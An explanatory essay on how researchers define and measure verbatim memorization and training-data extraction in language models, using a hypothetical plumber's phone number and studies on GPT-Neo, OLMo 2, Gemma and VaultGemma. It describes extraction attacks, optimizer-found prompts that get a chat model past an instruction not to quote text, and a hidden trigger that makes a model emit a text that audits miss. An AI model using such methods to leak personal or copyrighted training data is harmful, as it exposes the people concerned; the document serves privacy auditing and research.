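In a real training set, many different numbers would follow the words "My phone number is". Greedy decoding gives one continuation per prompt, so at most one of these numbers can be extracted with that prompt. The eight words "Dana Reyes, plumber, Leith. My phone number is" single out one page. If the model completes them correctly, and each word counts as a token, Dana's number would be extractable with 8 tokens of context but not with 4. The prompt "Call Dana Reyes the plumber on" no longer counts, whatever the model produces, because those words never precede the number in the training data.

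Longer prompts can reveal more memorized text. In a sample that over-represents repeated text, GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, reproduced the next 50 tokens of 33 percent of sequences when prompted with 50 tokens, and of 65 percent when prompted with 450. Carlini and colleagues call this the discoverability phenomenon. Text that appears only after a long exact prompt is hard for an attacker to extract, and hard for an auditor to find without the training data. Cooper and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that longer prefixes expose more only if there is more memorized text to expose, so a long prompt doesn't simply make a model produce any text the tester chooses.

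The 2022 definition also takes little computation to apply. Some alternatives require training hundreds or thousands of models to see what difference one text makes, whereas a prefix test needs one continuation per passage. Even so, a full test of the Pile, the 800-gigabyte public dataset used to train GPT-Neo, would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so the researchers tested samples of roughly 50,000 sequences.

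### Separating the attacker from the tester

Nasr and colleagues gave the two approaches separate names in 2023. Let X be the training set and Gen the model's generation routine (the model plus its decoding rule).

- **Extractable memorization.** An example x from X is extractably memorized if an adversary who cannot see X is able to construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.
- **Discoverable memorization.** For an example in X that consists of p followed by x, the text x is discoverably memorized if Gen(p) = x.

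Discoverable memorization is the 2022 definition renamed, without the fixed prompt length or the requirement of greedy decoding. If the model produces Dana's number when prompted with the words that precede it on the page, the number is discoverable. If the model produces it when prompted with "Call Dana Reyes the plumber on", the number is extractable, because anyone who has heard of Dana could write that prompt. If the page were longer and the model produced the number only when prompted with 200 words copied from it, the number would be discoverable but, for practical purposes, not extractable.

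The table sets the definitions against the five things that any extraction test has to fix.

| | Extractable (2020) | Extractable with k tokens (2022) or discoverable (2023) | Extractable (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Any string | The text that follows a given prefix in the training data | Any text in the training data |
| Access | Prompts and the model's probabilities | The continuation of one prompt | The continuations of any prompts |
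| Prior knowledge | Unlimited, since the prompt only has to exist | The true prefix | Anything except the training data |
| Budget | No limit | One continuation per passage | No limit |
| Check | None, though k-eidetic memorization adds a count of training documents | Comparison with the true suffix | Search of the training data |

In a prefix test, the same tester takes the prompt from the training data and compares the output with that data. Under the 2023 definition of extractable memorization, someone without the training data writes the prompt, but only someone with the data can confirm that the output belongs to it. An attacker might therefore obtain Dana's number without being able to tell it from an invented one.

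When a model's makers keep their training data secret, outsiders can't check directly whether an output came from it. Nasr and colleagues merged four large public datasets into a 9-terabyte collection and counted an output as training data if a long stretch of it appeared there. This method misses any training text outside the collection, so its results are underestimates. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) relies on the output itself. If a model produces a long enough passage that closely enough matches a book, memorization is by far the most plausible explanation, which implies that the book was in the training data.

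### Testing the two bounds on GPT-Neo 6B

By 2023, the two kinds of measurement gave very different results. In prefix tests, many models could complete roughly 1 percent of their training data, while the attack on GPT-2 had yielded only about 600 confirmed sequences from a 40-gigabyte dataset. Researchers treated the prefix result as an upper bound on what an attacker could extract, because the tester supplies text from the passage itself, which a real attacker would normally lack. The attack result was a lower bound, because more attempts or a better attack might recover more.

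Nasr and colleagues saw two possible reasons for the gap. Prompting with true prefixes might extract far more text than an outsider's prompts can, or the earlier attack might have produced plenty of training data that the researchers missed because they had to check outputs by hand. To find out, they repeated the attack on nine models with public training data, which they used only to check the outputs.

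1. They downloaded 100 megabytes of Wikipedia text and drew hundreds of millions of random five-token fragments from it as prompts.
2. They generated one continuation for each prompt.
3. They looked up the output in the model's training data with a suffix array. This is an index of every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there, so a program can find a string by repeatedly halving the list. For a trillion tokens, that takes about 40 steps.
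4. They counted an extraction as successful if the output contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that also appeared in the training data. They excluded degenerate text, such as repeated spaces or lists of numbers.

The threshold of 50 tokens is meant to rule out coincidence. Nasr and colleagues compared a large training set with news articles written after its creation to see how long a chance match could be. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. The 2022 paper had already used 50-token suffixes because they are well over the length of a typical English sentence. The amount of text in 50 tokens varies because model families divide text into tokens differently. Fifty tokens average about 25 words in GPT-Neo's training data, while Cooper and colleagues put the figure at about 37 words in 2026.

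With one billion generated tokens per model, the attack recovered between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences. Between 0.16 and 1.44 percent of all generated tokens belonged to such a sequence. The second explanation was therefore mostly right, and the manual check had largely limited the earlier attack. The attack also kept finding new sequences as the models generated more text. GPT-Neo 6B gave about 590,000 different sequences in the first billion tokens and more than 30 million after 500 billion.

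For GPT-Neo 6B, the researchers could also compare the two definitions on each of 16,647 sequences, because the 2022 study had published its prefix-test results for that model.

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted | 1,799 | 618 | 2,417 |
| Not extracted | 3,211 | 11,019 | 14,230 |
| Total | 5,010 | 11,637 | 16,647 |

The prefix test, which prompts the model with a sequence's true prefix, succeeded on 5,010 of the 16,647 sequences, or 30.1 percent. The attack, which used prompts of five random Wikipedia tokens, recovered 2,417, or 14.5 percent. It recovered 1,799 of the 5,010 sequences discoverable by the prefix test, or 35.9 percent (the paper gives 35).

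The 30.1 percent rate is far above the 1 percent for whole training sets, probably because the 2022 study mostly used samples with an excess of repeated text, which models memorize more readily. Among the sequences that the attack recovered, 74 percent were also discoverable, compared with 23 percent of the rest. The two tests clearly respond to the same thing, although they often give different results for a particular passage.

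The 3,211 sequences in the lower left cell are consistent with an upper bound. The paper labels them "not extractable", but the experiment shows only that they did not appear in several hundred billion tokens of output. A larger run would probably move some of them into the row above.

The upper right cell contains 618 sequences. It would be empty if discoverable memorization were strictly an upper bound. The bound holds for the totals, since 5,010 is more than 2,417, but it fails for individual texts. About a quarter of the extracted sequences had failed the prefix test, and 5.3 percent of the sequences that failed the test were extracted. A developer who used the test to decide which passages were safe would have been wrong about those 618.

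Nasr and colleagues suspect that the prefix test missed some memorized sequences because it used greedy decoding. The test gave the model one attempt and counted a sequence only if the greedy continuation matched, whereas the attack generated text on a huge scale. A sequence with a one-in-seven chance of appearing can fail the test and still turn up in the attack's output. The test may also have used an ineffective prefix, since a text that appears in several places in the training data has several true prefixes.

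The 2022 study had found signs of such misses. A wider search, which tracked 100 probable continuations at once, slightly increased the number of successes. Accepting any output that appeared anywhere in the training data, not just the expected suffix, increased the number considerably. The researchers did not use this check in their main experiments because it required too much computation.

The wording of the 2023 definition raises a separate problem for the claim that discoverable memorization is an upper bound on extractable memorization. With enough guesses, a person without the training data can construct any prompt, including the true prefix of every training passage. Read literally, the definition therefore makes every discoverable text extractable too, and extractable memorization becomes the larger category. Nasr and colleagues clearly mean something narrower, since they describe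 their subject as data that an adversary can recover efficiently. But their definition, unlike Bellare and Goldreich's, sets no limit on effort.

### What researchers and companies measure now

The percentages for GPT-Neo 6B, an old model, are of historical interest, but the prefix test is still widely used. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues described discoverable extraction as the standard metric in research and in reports on new models, although they proposed a stricter definition of extractable memorization with a matched control and a query budget. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024), a survey that covers papers up to late 2025, reports that researchers mostly use a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each.

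The terms are less settled than the method. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses "extractable" for text that a model completes from a prefix, as the 2022 paper did. Satvaty and colleagues rename another group's "k-extractable" as "k-discoverable" to avoid confusion. Anyone reading what share of a dataset is extractable has to check where the prompts came from.

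Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) follows the usual design. Google sampled training passages uniformly across its data sources, prompted each model with 50 tokens and compared the next 50 with the original. It counted a passage as exactly memorized if every token matched, and as approximately memorized if the two texts were within an edit distance of 10 percent, which allows about five tokens to be inserted, deleted or replaced. The looser check raised the count roughly 24-fold on average, so a model's measured memorization rate can depend heavily on the check. By these measures, Gemma 3 models memorized much less than Google's earlier models.

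The choice of passages can matter as much. Google applied the same test to *VaultGemma* (2025), a one-billion-weight model it trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can influence the model and adds random noise during training. Google detected no memorization on about one million uniformly sampled passages.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on a harder sample of 15,000 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, have a prefix with only one continuation there, and are not trivially repetitive. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on a similar recipe without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage instead of one, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 percent.

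These results are consistent with Google's. The privacy guarantee covers single stretches of 1,024 tokens and treats each repeated copy as separate, so it gives weaker protection to text that appears many times. A uniform sample contains little such text. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm that it contained their passages, as the definition of discoverable memorization requires. It probably did, because the passages occur often in the Pile.

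Other recent work varies the prompt or the number of attempts. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tests models without a prompt, with various cues and with the true prefix, then scores each setting against the true prefix. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier evaluations used greedy decoding or a single query, which may not match how people use models. Probabilistic versions of discoverable extraction address this by allowing repeated attempts.

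None of these changes would make the standard test count Dana's number on its own, because the number is only a few tokens long and the test requires a 50-token match. A model could give the number to everyone who asked for it and still have a memorization rate of zero. Google found no personal information in the Gemma 3 outputs it had classed as memorized, but its scan did not cover other outputs.

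Satvaty and colleagues describe a definition by Zhou and colleagues that fits this case better. Suppose a training passage links several entities, such as a name, a trade, a town and a phone number. The model shows entity-level memorization if a prompt containing some of them makes it produce one of the others, in any wording. By this definition, a model that answers a question about a plumber called Dana Reyes with "You can reach her on 555-6789" has memorized her number. The definition sets no minimum length for the match, so a model could meet it by producing a common or easily guessed entity that it hadn't memorized.

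## When does recovered text not come from memory?

A model can produce a passage word for word without having memorized it. Sometimes the tester has supplied the passage, either in the prompt or by picking it out of many outputs. Sometimes the passage is so predictable that any capable model would write it. A definition of memorization that ignores these cases will include text the model hasn't memorized.

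### Prompts that supply the text

Recovered text can come from the prompt, most simply when the prompt asks a model to repeat a sentence. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their 2020 definition does not exclude this case, and they add that simple repairs fail. For example, a rule against prompts that contain the target text would still allow a prompt that gives the text in capitals and asks for it in lower case.

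In 2026, Cooper and colleagues tested repeat-after-me prompts on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model with public training data. They took the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from the training data and of 3,000 entries that postdate it, and asked the model to repeat each passage exactly. It copied 70.1 percent of the training passages and 70.6 percent of the others, a difference well within sampling error. Someone who tested only the training passages might have concluded that the model had memorized 70 percent of them.

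One remedy is to require a prompt shorter than the text it brings out. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define the adversarial compression ratio of a text y for a model M as

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x\*|,

where x\* is the shortest prompt that makes M produce y under greedy decoding, and the bars count tokens. A training text counts as memorized if its ratio exceeds a threshold, which they set to 1 in their experiments. If few tokens bring out many, they argue, the weights must somehow store the text.

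Schwarzschild and colleagues allow the prompt to be gibberish, and they have a good reason. A company can instruct its chat model not to quote a certain text, and the model will then fail a prefix test even though its weights haven't changed. The researchers told a Llama 2 chat model not to give famous quotations, and it refused to give one, but adding a few tokens chosen by an optimizer made it produce the quotation.

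Nobody can search all possible prompts, so Schwarzschild and colleagues' algorithm approximates the shortest one that produces the target text. It starts with five random tokens and repeatedly changes them to make the target more probable. If the prompt succeeds, the algorithm tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model trained on the Pile, it found prompts shorter than the text itself for almost half of a set of famous quotations and for some Wikipedia sentences. It found none for 100 strings of random tokens or for sentences from Associated Press articles written after the model's training. The researchers took these two controls as evidence that the method rarely gives false positives.

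Cooper and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 13B. For the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", they found a 14-token prompt that produced the 17-token text, a ratio of 1.21. They then tested a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. A 22-token prompt produced the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05. The definition applies only to training text, so Brunson's remark doesn't count as memorized. But the example shows that finding a prompt shorter than the text it produces doesn't prove the model stored that text.

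The Brunson prompt reuses much of the remark, including the words "allowed", "worst", "THEN go do about" and "possible scenario". Cooper and colleagues suggest penalizing a prompt for every target token it reuses, though they have not tested this. They also relaxed the test for success, because in 11 of their 16 runs, prompts that the published code had marked as successful did not produce the target under greedy decoding. They instead accepted a prompt if it gave the target's tokens a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9, which puts the whole 23-token remark at about 9 percent or more. The Brunson prompt may therefore not meet the original definition. One example also doesn't show how often unseen text would pass, and the result for the news sentences suggests that it would be uncommon.

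### What a storage customer brings to the test

In a POR, the customer who runs the extractor supplies almost none of the information in the recovered file. In Juels and Kaliski's sentinel scheme, the customer's key is independent of the file, and the extractor's challenges only request blocks at certain positions. The file in their example is 2 gigabytes, or about 17 billion bits. If the key has 128 bits and the file is unpredictable, the inequality of Paterson and colleagues requires nearly all the file's information to come from the server.

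The final check against the file's authentication code gives an extractor very little information. The extractor could make up candidate files and test each one, but a million attempts would provide only about 20 bits, a negligible amount compared with 17 billion bits.

The scheme's encryption also handles predictable files. If a customer stores a public-domain novel, a server that deletes it can't pass an audit by downloading another copy, because it must return blocks that were encrypted and shuffled with a key it lacks. Web pages enter a training set unencrypted, so a language model's correct guesses count as memorization.

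### An accounting in bits

The same accounting can be applied to prompts. This is an informal argument, not an established result, as no published source seems to set it out in quite this form.

If a predictor that has not been exposed to a certain text, such as a good language model trained on other data, gives the text a probability of 2^(−b), the text has an information content of b bits. Suppose the model under test has not been exposed to the text either, and its prompts and samples yield N outputs. If the predictor describes the source of the text accurately, the chance that a text with an information content of b bits or more is among those outputs is at most N × 2^(−b).

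The tester lengthens the list in two ways:

- **Choosing the prompt.** With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^ℓ prompts of ℓ tokens. A tester who picks one of them with the target in view can supply up to ℓ × log₂ V bits.
- **Choosing the output.** A checker who compares n outputs with the target and keeps the one that matches supplies up to log₂ n bits.

The balance that the tester's choices cannot explain is

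b − ℓ log₂ V − log₂ n.

If the balance is 20 bits, the chance of such a recovery without memorization is at most one in a million. If the balance is zero or less, the recovery is not evidence either way.

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each freely chosen prompt token can carry about 15 bits. A good predictor can encode ordinary prose in far fewer, roughly 3 bits per token. At that rate, Brunson's remark takes about 69 bits, whereas a 22-token prompt can carry 330. The Gretzky line takes about 51 bits, and its prompt can carry 210. This comparison therefore does not show that the model memorized either line, although it may well have memorized the Gretzky line. For prose of this kind, the compression ratio would have to exceed about 5 before the text required more bits than the prompt could carry.

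This also explains why the random strings never compressed. Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, and there are far fewer short prompts than long strings. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, fewer than one random string in tens of thousands can have a prompt shorter than itself, whatever the model, so the control was almost certain to pass. The news sentences were the real test, and they show that an optimizer uses only a small part of a prompt's capacity. A negative balance therefore doesn't prove that the prompt supplied the text. Schwarzschild and colleagues allow for other thresholds, such as the text's compression ratio under an ordinary compression program or under a language model that was not trained on it.

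In a prefix test, the tester doesn't tailor the prefix to the suffix, so the bits in the prompt aren't counted. But b must be the number of bits needed to encode the suffix given that prefix. If the prefix ends "one, two, three, four", the next few words take almost no bits to encode.

The correction for the checker's help matters most for short targets. A random seven-digit phone number contains 23.3 bits. If a model gives Dana Reyes's number at the first request, all 23 bits remain. If the tester finds it among 1,000 outputs, 13 bits remain, which corresponds to a 1 in 10,000 chance that 1,000 random guesses would include it. Ten million different outputs would include every possible number, so no bits remain. When an output may match any training passage, the number of passages also counts. In the largest attack by Nasr and colleagues, the 500 billion generated tokens account for about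 39 bits, and a search through a trillion tokens of training data would add about 40. A 50-token match, at roughly 150 bits, easily exceeds this total, but a 25-token match, at roughly 75 bits, does not.

The nearest published counterpart is in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026). In its extraction game, an attacker who knows a public prefix may submit m guesses at the secret text that follows it. Without the model, the attacker succeeds with probability at most m × 2^(−H), where H is the number of bits in the most likely secret, given everything else the attacker knows. Doubling the number of guesses has the same effect on this bound as reducing H by one bit. The game makes no deduction for prompts because its rules forbid prompts that depend on the secret.

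Che and colleagues use this baseline to work out when differential privacy is enough to prevent extraction. If ε measures how much one training example can affect the model, the attacker's chance stays below τ (which may be at most one half) whenever

H ≥ ε log₂ e + log₂(m/τ).

For ε = 2, 1,000 guesses and a 1 percent risk, the right-hand side is 19.5 bits. The guarantee covers a random seven-digit number but not a random four-digit PIN, which has only 13.3 bits.

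The hard part is estimating b, which requires a predictor that has not seen the text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference model and counts the bits by which the tested model improves on it. If the reference gives a text probability 2^(−150) and the tested model gives it 2^(−30), the measured memorization is 120 bits. For real text, the reference is a larger model trained on a superset of the tested model's data, so it has seen the text too, and the measure may come out too low.

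### Predictable text

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, examined passages from the Pile for which the Pythia models, given a 32-token prompt, reproduce the next 32 tokens exactly. They separated out passages that follow a template with one logical continuation, such as a repeated phrase or a list like "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". A model can reproduce such a passage perfectly even if it never appeared in training.

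The number of these passages hardly rose with model size, so the smallest models could already continue repetitions and number sequences almost as well as the largest. But the share of completed passages that were neither heavily repeated nor templates grew from 4.49 percent in the 70-million-weight model to 11.34 percent in the 12-billion-weight one. This would make sense if continuing a template takes less storage than reproducing a rare passage. However, the sorting rules catch only repetition and counting, and Prashanth and colleagues found that their remaining category still contained plenty of templates, including legal and liturgical text.

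Short continuations raise the same difficulty even when no template is visible. Ten tokens may just be the end of a stock phrase, and a tester can't list every stock phrase in advance.

### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues avoid having to judge how predictable each text is by measuring how easily the model produces comparable texts that it can't have memorized. They claim memorization only for texts that the model produces more easily than these. This comparison is the verification step, the last of the five components of their extraction procedure.

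1. The tester fixes the model, decoding rule, prompts and scoring method, along with an acceptable false-positive rate α, before seeing any scores. The score is typically the generation probability of the text, or of any text within a set edit distance of it.
2. The tester collects N matched controls. These are texts known to be absent from the training data, with the same source, format and length as the texts under test.
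3. The tester scores the controls and the candidate text s in exactly the same way.
4. The conformal p-value of s is the share of all N + 1 scores that are at least as high as the candidate's:

   p̂(s) = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

5. If p̂(s) ≤ α, the tester claims that the model has memorized s. Otherwise the tester makes no claim.

Equivalently, the candidate has to score strictly higher than the K-th highest control, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down. The false-positive rate is then at most α_N = K/(N + 1).

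For example, take 39 controls and α = 5 percent, so K = 2. Suppose the three highest control scores are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05. A candidate that scores 0.20 has one control above it, so its p-value is 2/40, or 5 percent, and it passes. A candidate that scores 0.12 ties with the second-highest control, so its p-value is 3/40, or 7.5 percent, and it fails. With only 15 controls, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/16, or 6.25 percent, so no candidate could pass at 5 percent.

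The guarantee holds because an unseen candidate drawn in the same way as the controls is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 scores. It therefore lands among the top K with probability K/(N + 1). Ties can only reduce the number of claims. This requires no assumptions about how the model works or how the scores are distributed.

The test therefore doesn't need to ban particular prompts. If a prompt contains the text, controls score as high as training passages, the threshold rises with them, and no candidate passes. An optimizer that can make the model output almost any text has the same effect. *Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?*, a workshop paper that also computes false-positive rates, reports that stronger extraction attacks often find more text but tend to produce more false positives. At the same false-positive rate, some of the compute-intensive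 methods extracted less than simpler ones.

Cooper and colleagues describe the limits of this guarantee. It applies to one candidate at a time, so a tester who runs 10,000 unseen texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent should expect about ten false claims of memorization. It is also an average over possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1 percent, the actual rate lies between 0.032 and 0.205 percent for 95 percent of those sets. A candidate that fails the test may still be memorized in a way that the chosen prompts don't bring out.

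Above all, the controls must be text the model has not seen, and they must be similar to the candidates. A control that contains old text the model did see may score high and raise the threshold, so the tester claims memorization too rarely. If the controls are less predictable than the candidates, the threshold is too low and the tester claims memorization too often. Some texts have no good match. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use other unseen mysteries and qualify the claim. A POR avoids this problem because the customer creates the unpredictable part of the test.

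### Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They drew 5,000 passages at random from Wikipedia entries in its training data dated January 2021 to December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a suffix of either 10 or 50 tokens. They first used greedy decoding and exact matching, then computed each suffix's generation probability under top-k decoding with k = 40.

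| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor set by the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold at a false-positive rate of about 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, less the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced 377 of the 5,000 training passages and 91 of the 5,000 controls, which the model supposedly could not have memorized. The rate for unseen text was thus about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate, and the test doesn't show which of the 377 passages the model would have reproduced without memorizing them. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 37 training passages and one control, but that control contained text from the training data. The true rate for unseen text is therefore lower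 than 0.04 percent.

The lower half of the table reverses the order of the two suffix lengths. By greedy decoding, the model reproduces ten times as many short suffixes as long ones. But unseen 10-token suffixes often have very high probabilities, so a training suffix has to be almost certain before it stands out. Hardly any unseen 50-token suffix has a probability above about one in 112,000, so a training suffix above that level is already good evidence of memorization. At the same false-positive rate, the longer suffixes reveal two and a half times as much memorization. (Whether anyone could extract a text with so low a probability depends on how many attempts they have.)

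These rates are for random Wikipedia passages and one family of models. A single book has no population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues use a later book by the same author for comparison.

### Completing text that was never in the training data

Because some text is predictable, some researchers have asked whether extraction shows anything about training data at all. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and found 151,598 documents whose first 25 tokens made the model with 1.6 billion weights produce the next 25. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 percent of them.

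Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-weight version of OLMo 2. They removed 1,000 sequences from the training data, and the new model completed 74.4 percent of them. Many of the sequences they had found were software licences and website boilerplate. As in the original experiment, they removed only verbatim copies.

One sequence that Liu and colleagues deleted from the training data came from a genealogy site and began "Mienert-barth Surname History". The retrained model still completed it exactly, including the site's misspelling "knowldge", which it could not have worked out from general knowledge of English. The site evidently used the same paragraph for other surnames, so the model needed only to copy the name from the prompt. When Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random selection of the deleted sequences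 that the retrained model could still complete, they found near-copies of every one.

The strictest filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, which removed almost a third of the training data. The retrained model completed only about 1 percent of the sequences, mostly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

In a second experiment, they took new texts of about 250 tokens, made up to 2,000 copies of each, and altered the copies, for example by replacing every second token with a random one or flipping the case of letters at random. After brief further training on the altered copies, several models could complete the original text, although no long run of its tokens appeared anywhere in the data. Even a model with half a billion weights succeeded when every second token had been replaced.

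Morris and colleagues raise a similar doubt with a different experiment. They trained models on increasingly large, deduplicated sets of 64-token web passages, then tested whether the models could complete the training passages and 10,000 unseen ones from their first 32 tokens. With very small sets, the models completed every training passage. As the sets grew, the completion rate for training passages fell until it levelled off at almost exactly the rate for unseen passages. Morris and colleagues conclude that, for large enough deduplicated datasets, successful extraction is entirely due to generalization.

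Cooper and colleagues reply that neither group removed near-copies of training data from the texts it treated as unseen. By their own definition, a text counts as unseen only if the training data has nothing within a set edit distance of it. A model that completes a text after seeing a near-copy in training has memorized the near-copy. They add that a negative result from one extraction procedure is not evidence about calibrated claims made with another.

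The reply is convincing about the 40 percent, and Liu and colleagues' own evidence supports it. They describe many of the surviving sequences as members of the training data in all but the formal sense. They rightly reject a definition of membership based on exact overlap, because a checker who searches training data only for exact matches will wrongly treat some memorized text as unseen. The 1 percent that survived the strictest filter is mostly predictable text, which matched controls would detect.

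The reply settles less about Morris and colleagues, who removed repeated passages and compared training passages with unseen passages from the same source, which is already a matched comparison. Equal rates mean that this comparison supports no claim of memorization, and Cooper and colleagues' own test would find the same. But templates like the one on the genealogy site can remain after exact repeats are removed and raise both rates alike, so equal rates don't show that every success came from generalization. The result also doesn't carry over to other kinds of models and data. For example, OLMo 2 reproduced 37 long suffixes from its training data and one from the controls.

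The dispute matters most when someone wants to know where a text came from. Suppose thirty directories have copied Dana's web page, and a company removes only the original before training a model. If the model completes a paragraph from the page, it has memorized that paragraph, but its output can't show that the company used Dana's own page.

### Models trained without the text

Counterfactual memorization is a definition that addresses the single page. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced it for language models in order to filter out common memorization, such as general knowledge. As *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* restates it, the memorization of a training example x is

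mem(x) = E[ L(A(S), x) ] − E[ L(A(S′), x) ],

where A is the training algorithm, S is a random subset of the data that contains x, S′ is one that does not, and L measures how accurately a model predicts x. The symbol E stands for an average over subsets and over the randomness of training. If models trained with Dana's page complete it 70 percent of the time and models trained without it 5 percent of the time, the page scores 0.65. A list of Roman numerals scores about zero, because models complete it either way.

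Satvaty and colleagues report that the original experiments used 400 models. The high-scoring examples were mostly unconventional texts, such as tables, bullet lists, multilingual text and passages in capitals.

Counterfactual memorization and the matched comparison both subtract what a model could do without training on the text. The matched comparison estimates this by testing the same model on control texts that resemble the original. Counterfactual memorization tests other models on the original text, which avoids the need for matched texts but requires training many models. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider this impractical for legal disputes. Even the 2021 experiments on counterfactual memorization used models orders of magnitude smaller than GPT-3.

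Counterfactual memorization and the matched comparison also disagree about text with many copies. If thirty directories have copied Dana's page, models trained without the original may complete it 68 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for models trained with it, so its counterfactual memorization is only 0.02. The 40 percent of sequences that survived deletion in Liu and colleagues' experiment would also score low. A matched comparison would class many of these texts as memorized, since the model completes them far more readily than comparable unseen text. A famous quotation can have counterfactual memorization close to zero even if the model recites it every time. The measure shows how much one training example contributed, which is useful to someone who wants a company to delete that example, but it can badly understate how much of a text the model encodes.

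Che and colleagues prove that a text can have a high counterfactual memorization score even though nobody can extract it. They also construct a case where a secret trigger makes the model output a whole text, although the text's scores give no sign of memorization. Both results hold at least for the scores researchers normally use, which depend only on the model's predictions along the text's own words. In an experiment with language models of more than a billion weights, a single prompt with the trigger recovered the text verbatim, while standard audits did not detect it. A matched comparison that prompts only with the true prefix would also miss this text, because its score comes from the same predictions.

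## Can tests on parts show that the whole is held?

An audit of a few blocks can support a conclusion about the whole file because the customer encoded, encrypted and shuffled the file before uploading it. Nobody prepares a novel this way before training a language model on it, so if the model recites one page, no theorem shows that it can recite the next.

Juels and Kaliski note that a customer who has kept a copy of the file doesn't need a POR, because they can request random blocks and compare them with the copy. Someone who wants to know whether a model holds a book usually has the book too, and can test random passages in the same way. Suppose the model reproduces all 300 passages tested. A model that could reproduce no more than 99 percent of the book's passages would do this at most 5 percent of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident that the true share is higher. In a POR,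 the error-correcting code would restore the rest. But 1 percent of *The Great Gatsby* is about 2,700 characters, or more than a page, and the model may not hold that text at all.

Recall of many books is much patchier than this. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, which was in its training data. The model could reproduce most of the book, but there were gaps, including one from about the 75,000th to the 120,000th character. Lengthening the prompts from 25 tokens to 800 did not close them.

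A recalled passage may not come from the book. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce text in four small areas of Coates's book, including verses from the King James Bible and a quotation from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, both of which appear all over the web. Similarly, the seven largest models in the study all reproduced the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain its most quoted lines. Copies on the web give a text some redundancy, as an error-correcting code does, but they mostly repeat the famous parts.

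### Canaries and sentinels

A developer who controls the training data can plant random strings in it, as a storage customer plants sentinels in a file. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) proposed this test and called the strings canaries. The test has three steps.

1. The tester chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. The tester draws the digits at random and adds the sentence to the training data, once or many times.
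3. After training, the tester computes the probability that the model gives the sentence with each of the billion possible numbers, and ranks the numbers from most to least probable.

The result is the canary's exposure,

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank,

where |R| is the number of possible canaries, here a billion. A canary in first place has an exposure of about 29.9 bits, and one in thousandth place has about 19.9. If planting the canary had no effect on the model, its exposure would be 1 bit or less about half the time.

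Carlini and colleagues planted the number 281265017 in 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. Of the billion possible numbers, the model gave the planted one the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, 281265117, which differs by one digit. A number that nobody had planted would rank first only one time in a billion, so this is better evidence of memorization than most tests on ordinary text can provide. The other 999,999,999 numbers are also perfect controls, so there is no need to search for matched ones. Yet a greedy prompt test would have missed the planted number, because the model's most probable next digit after "The random number is" was 0.

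Sentinels and canaries are both random, and the tester knows exactly what to look for, but they differ in what they show about the rest of the data. A server can't tell sentinels from the file's own blocks, so it loses both at about the same rate. A canary usually looks nothing like the text around it, so a model may learn it more easily or less easily than that text.

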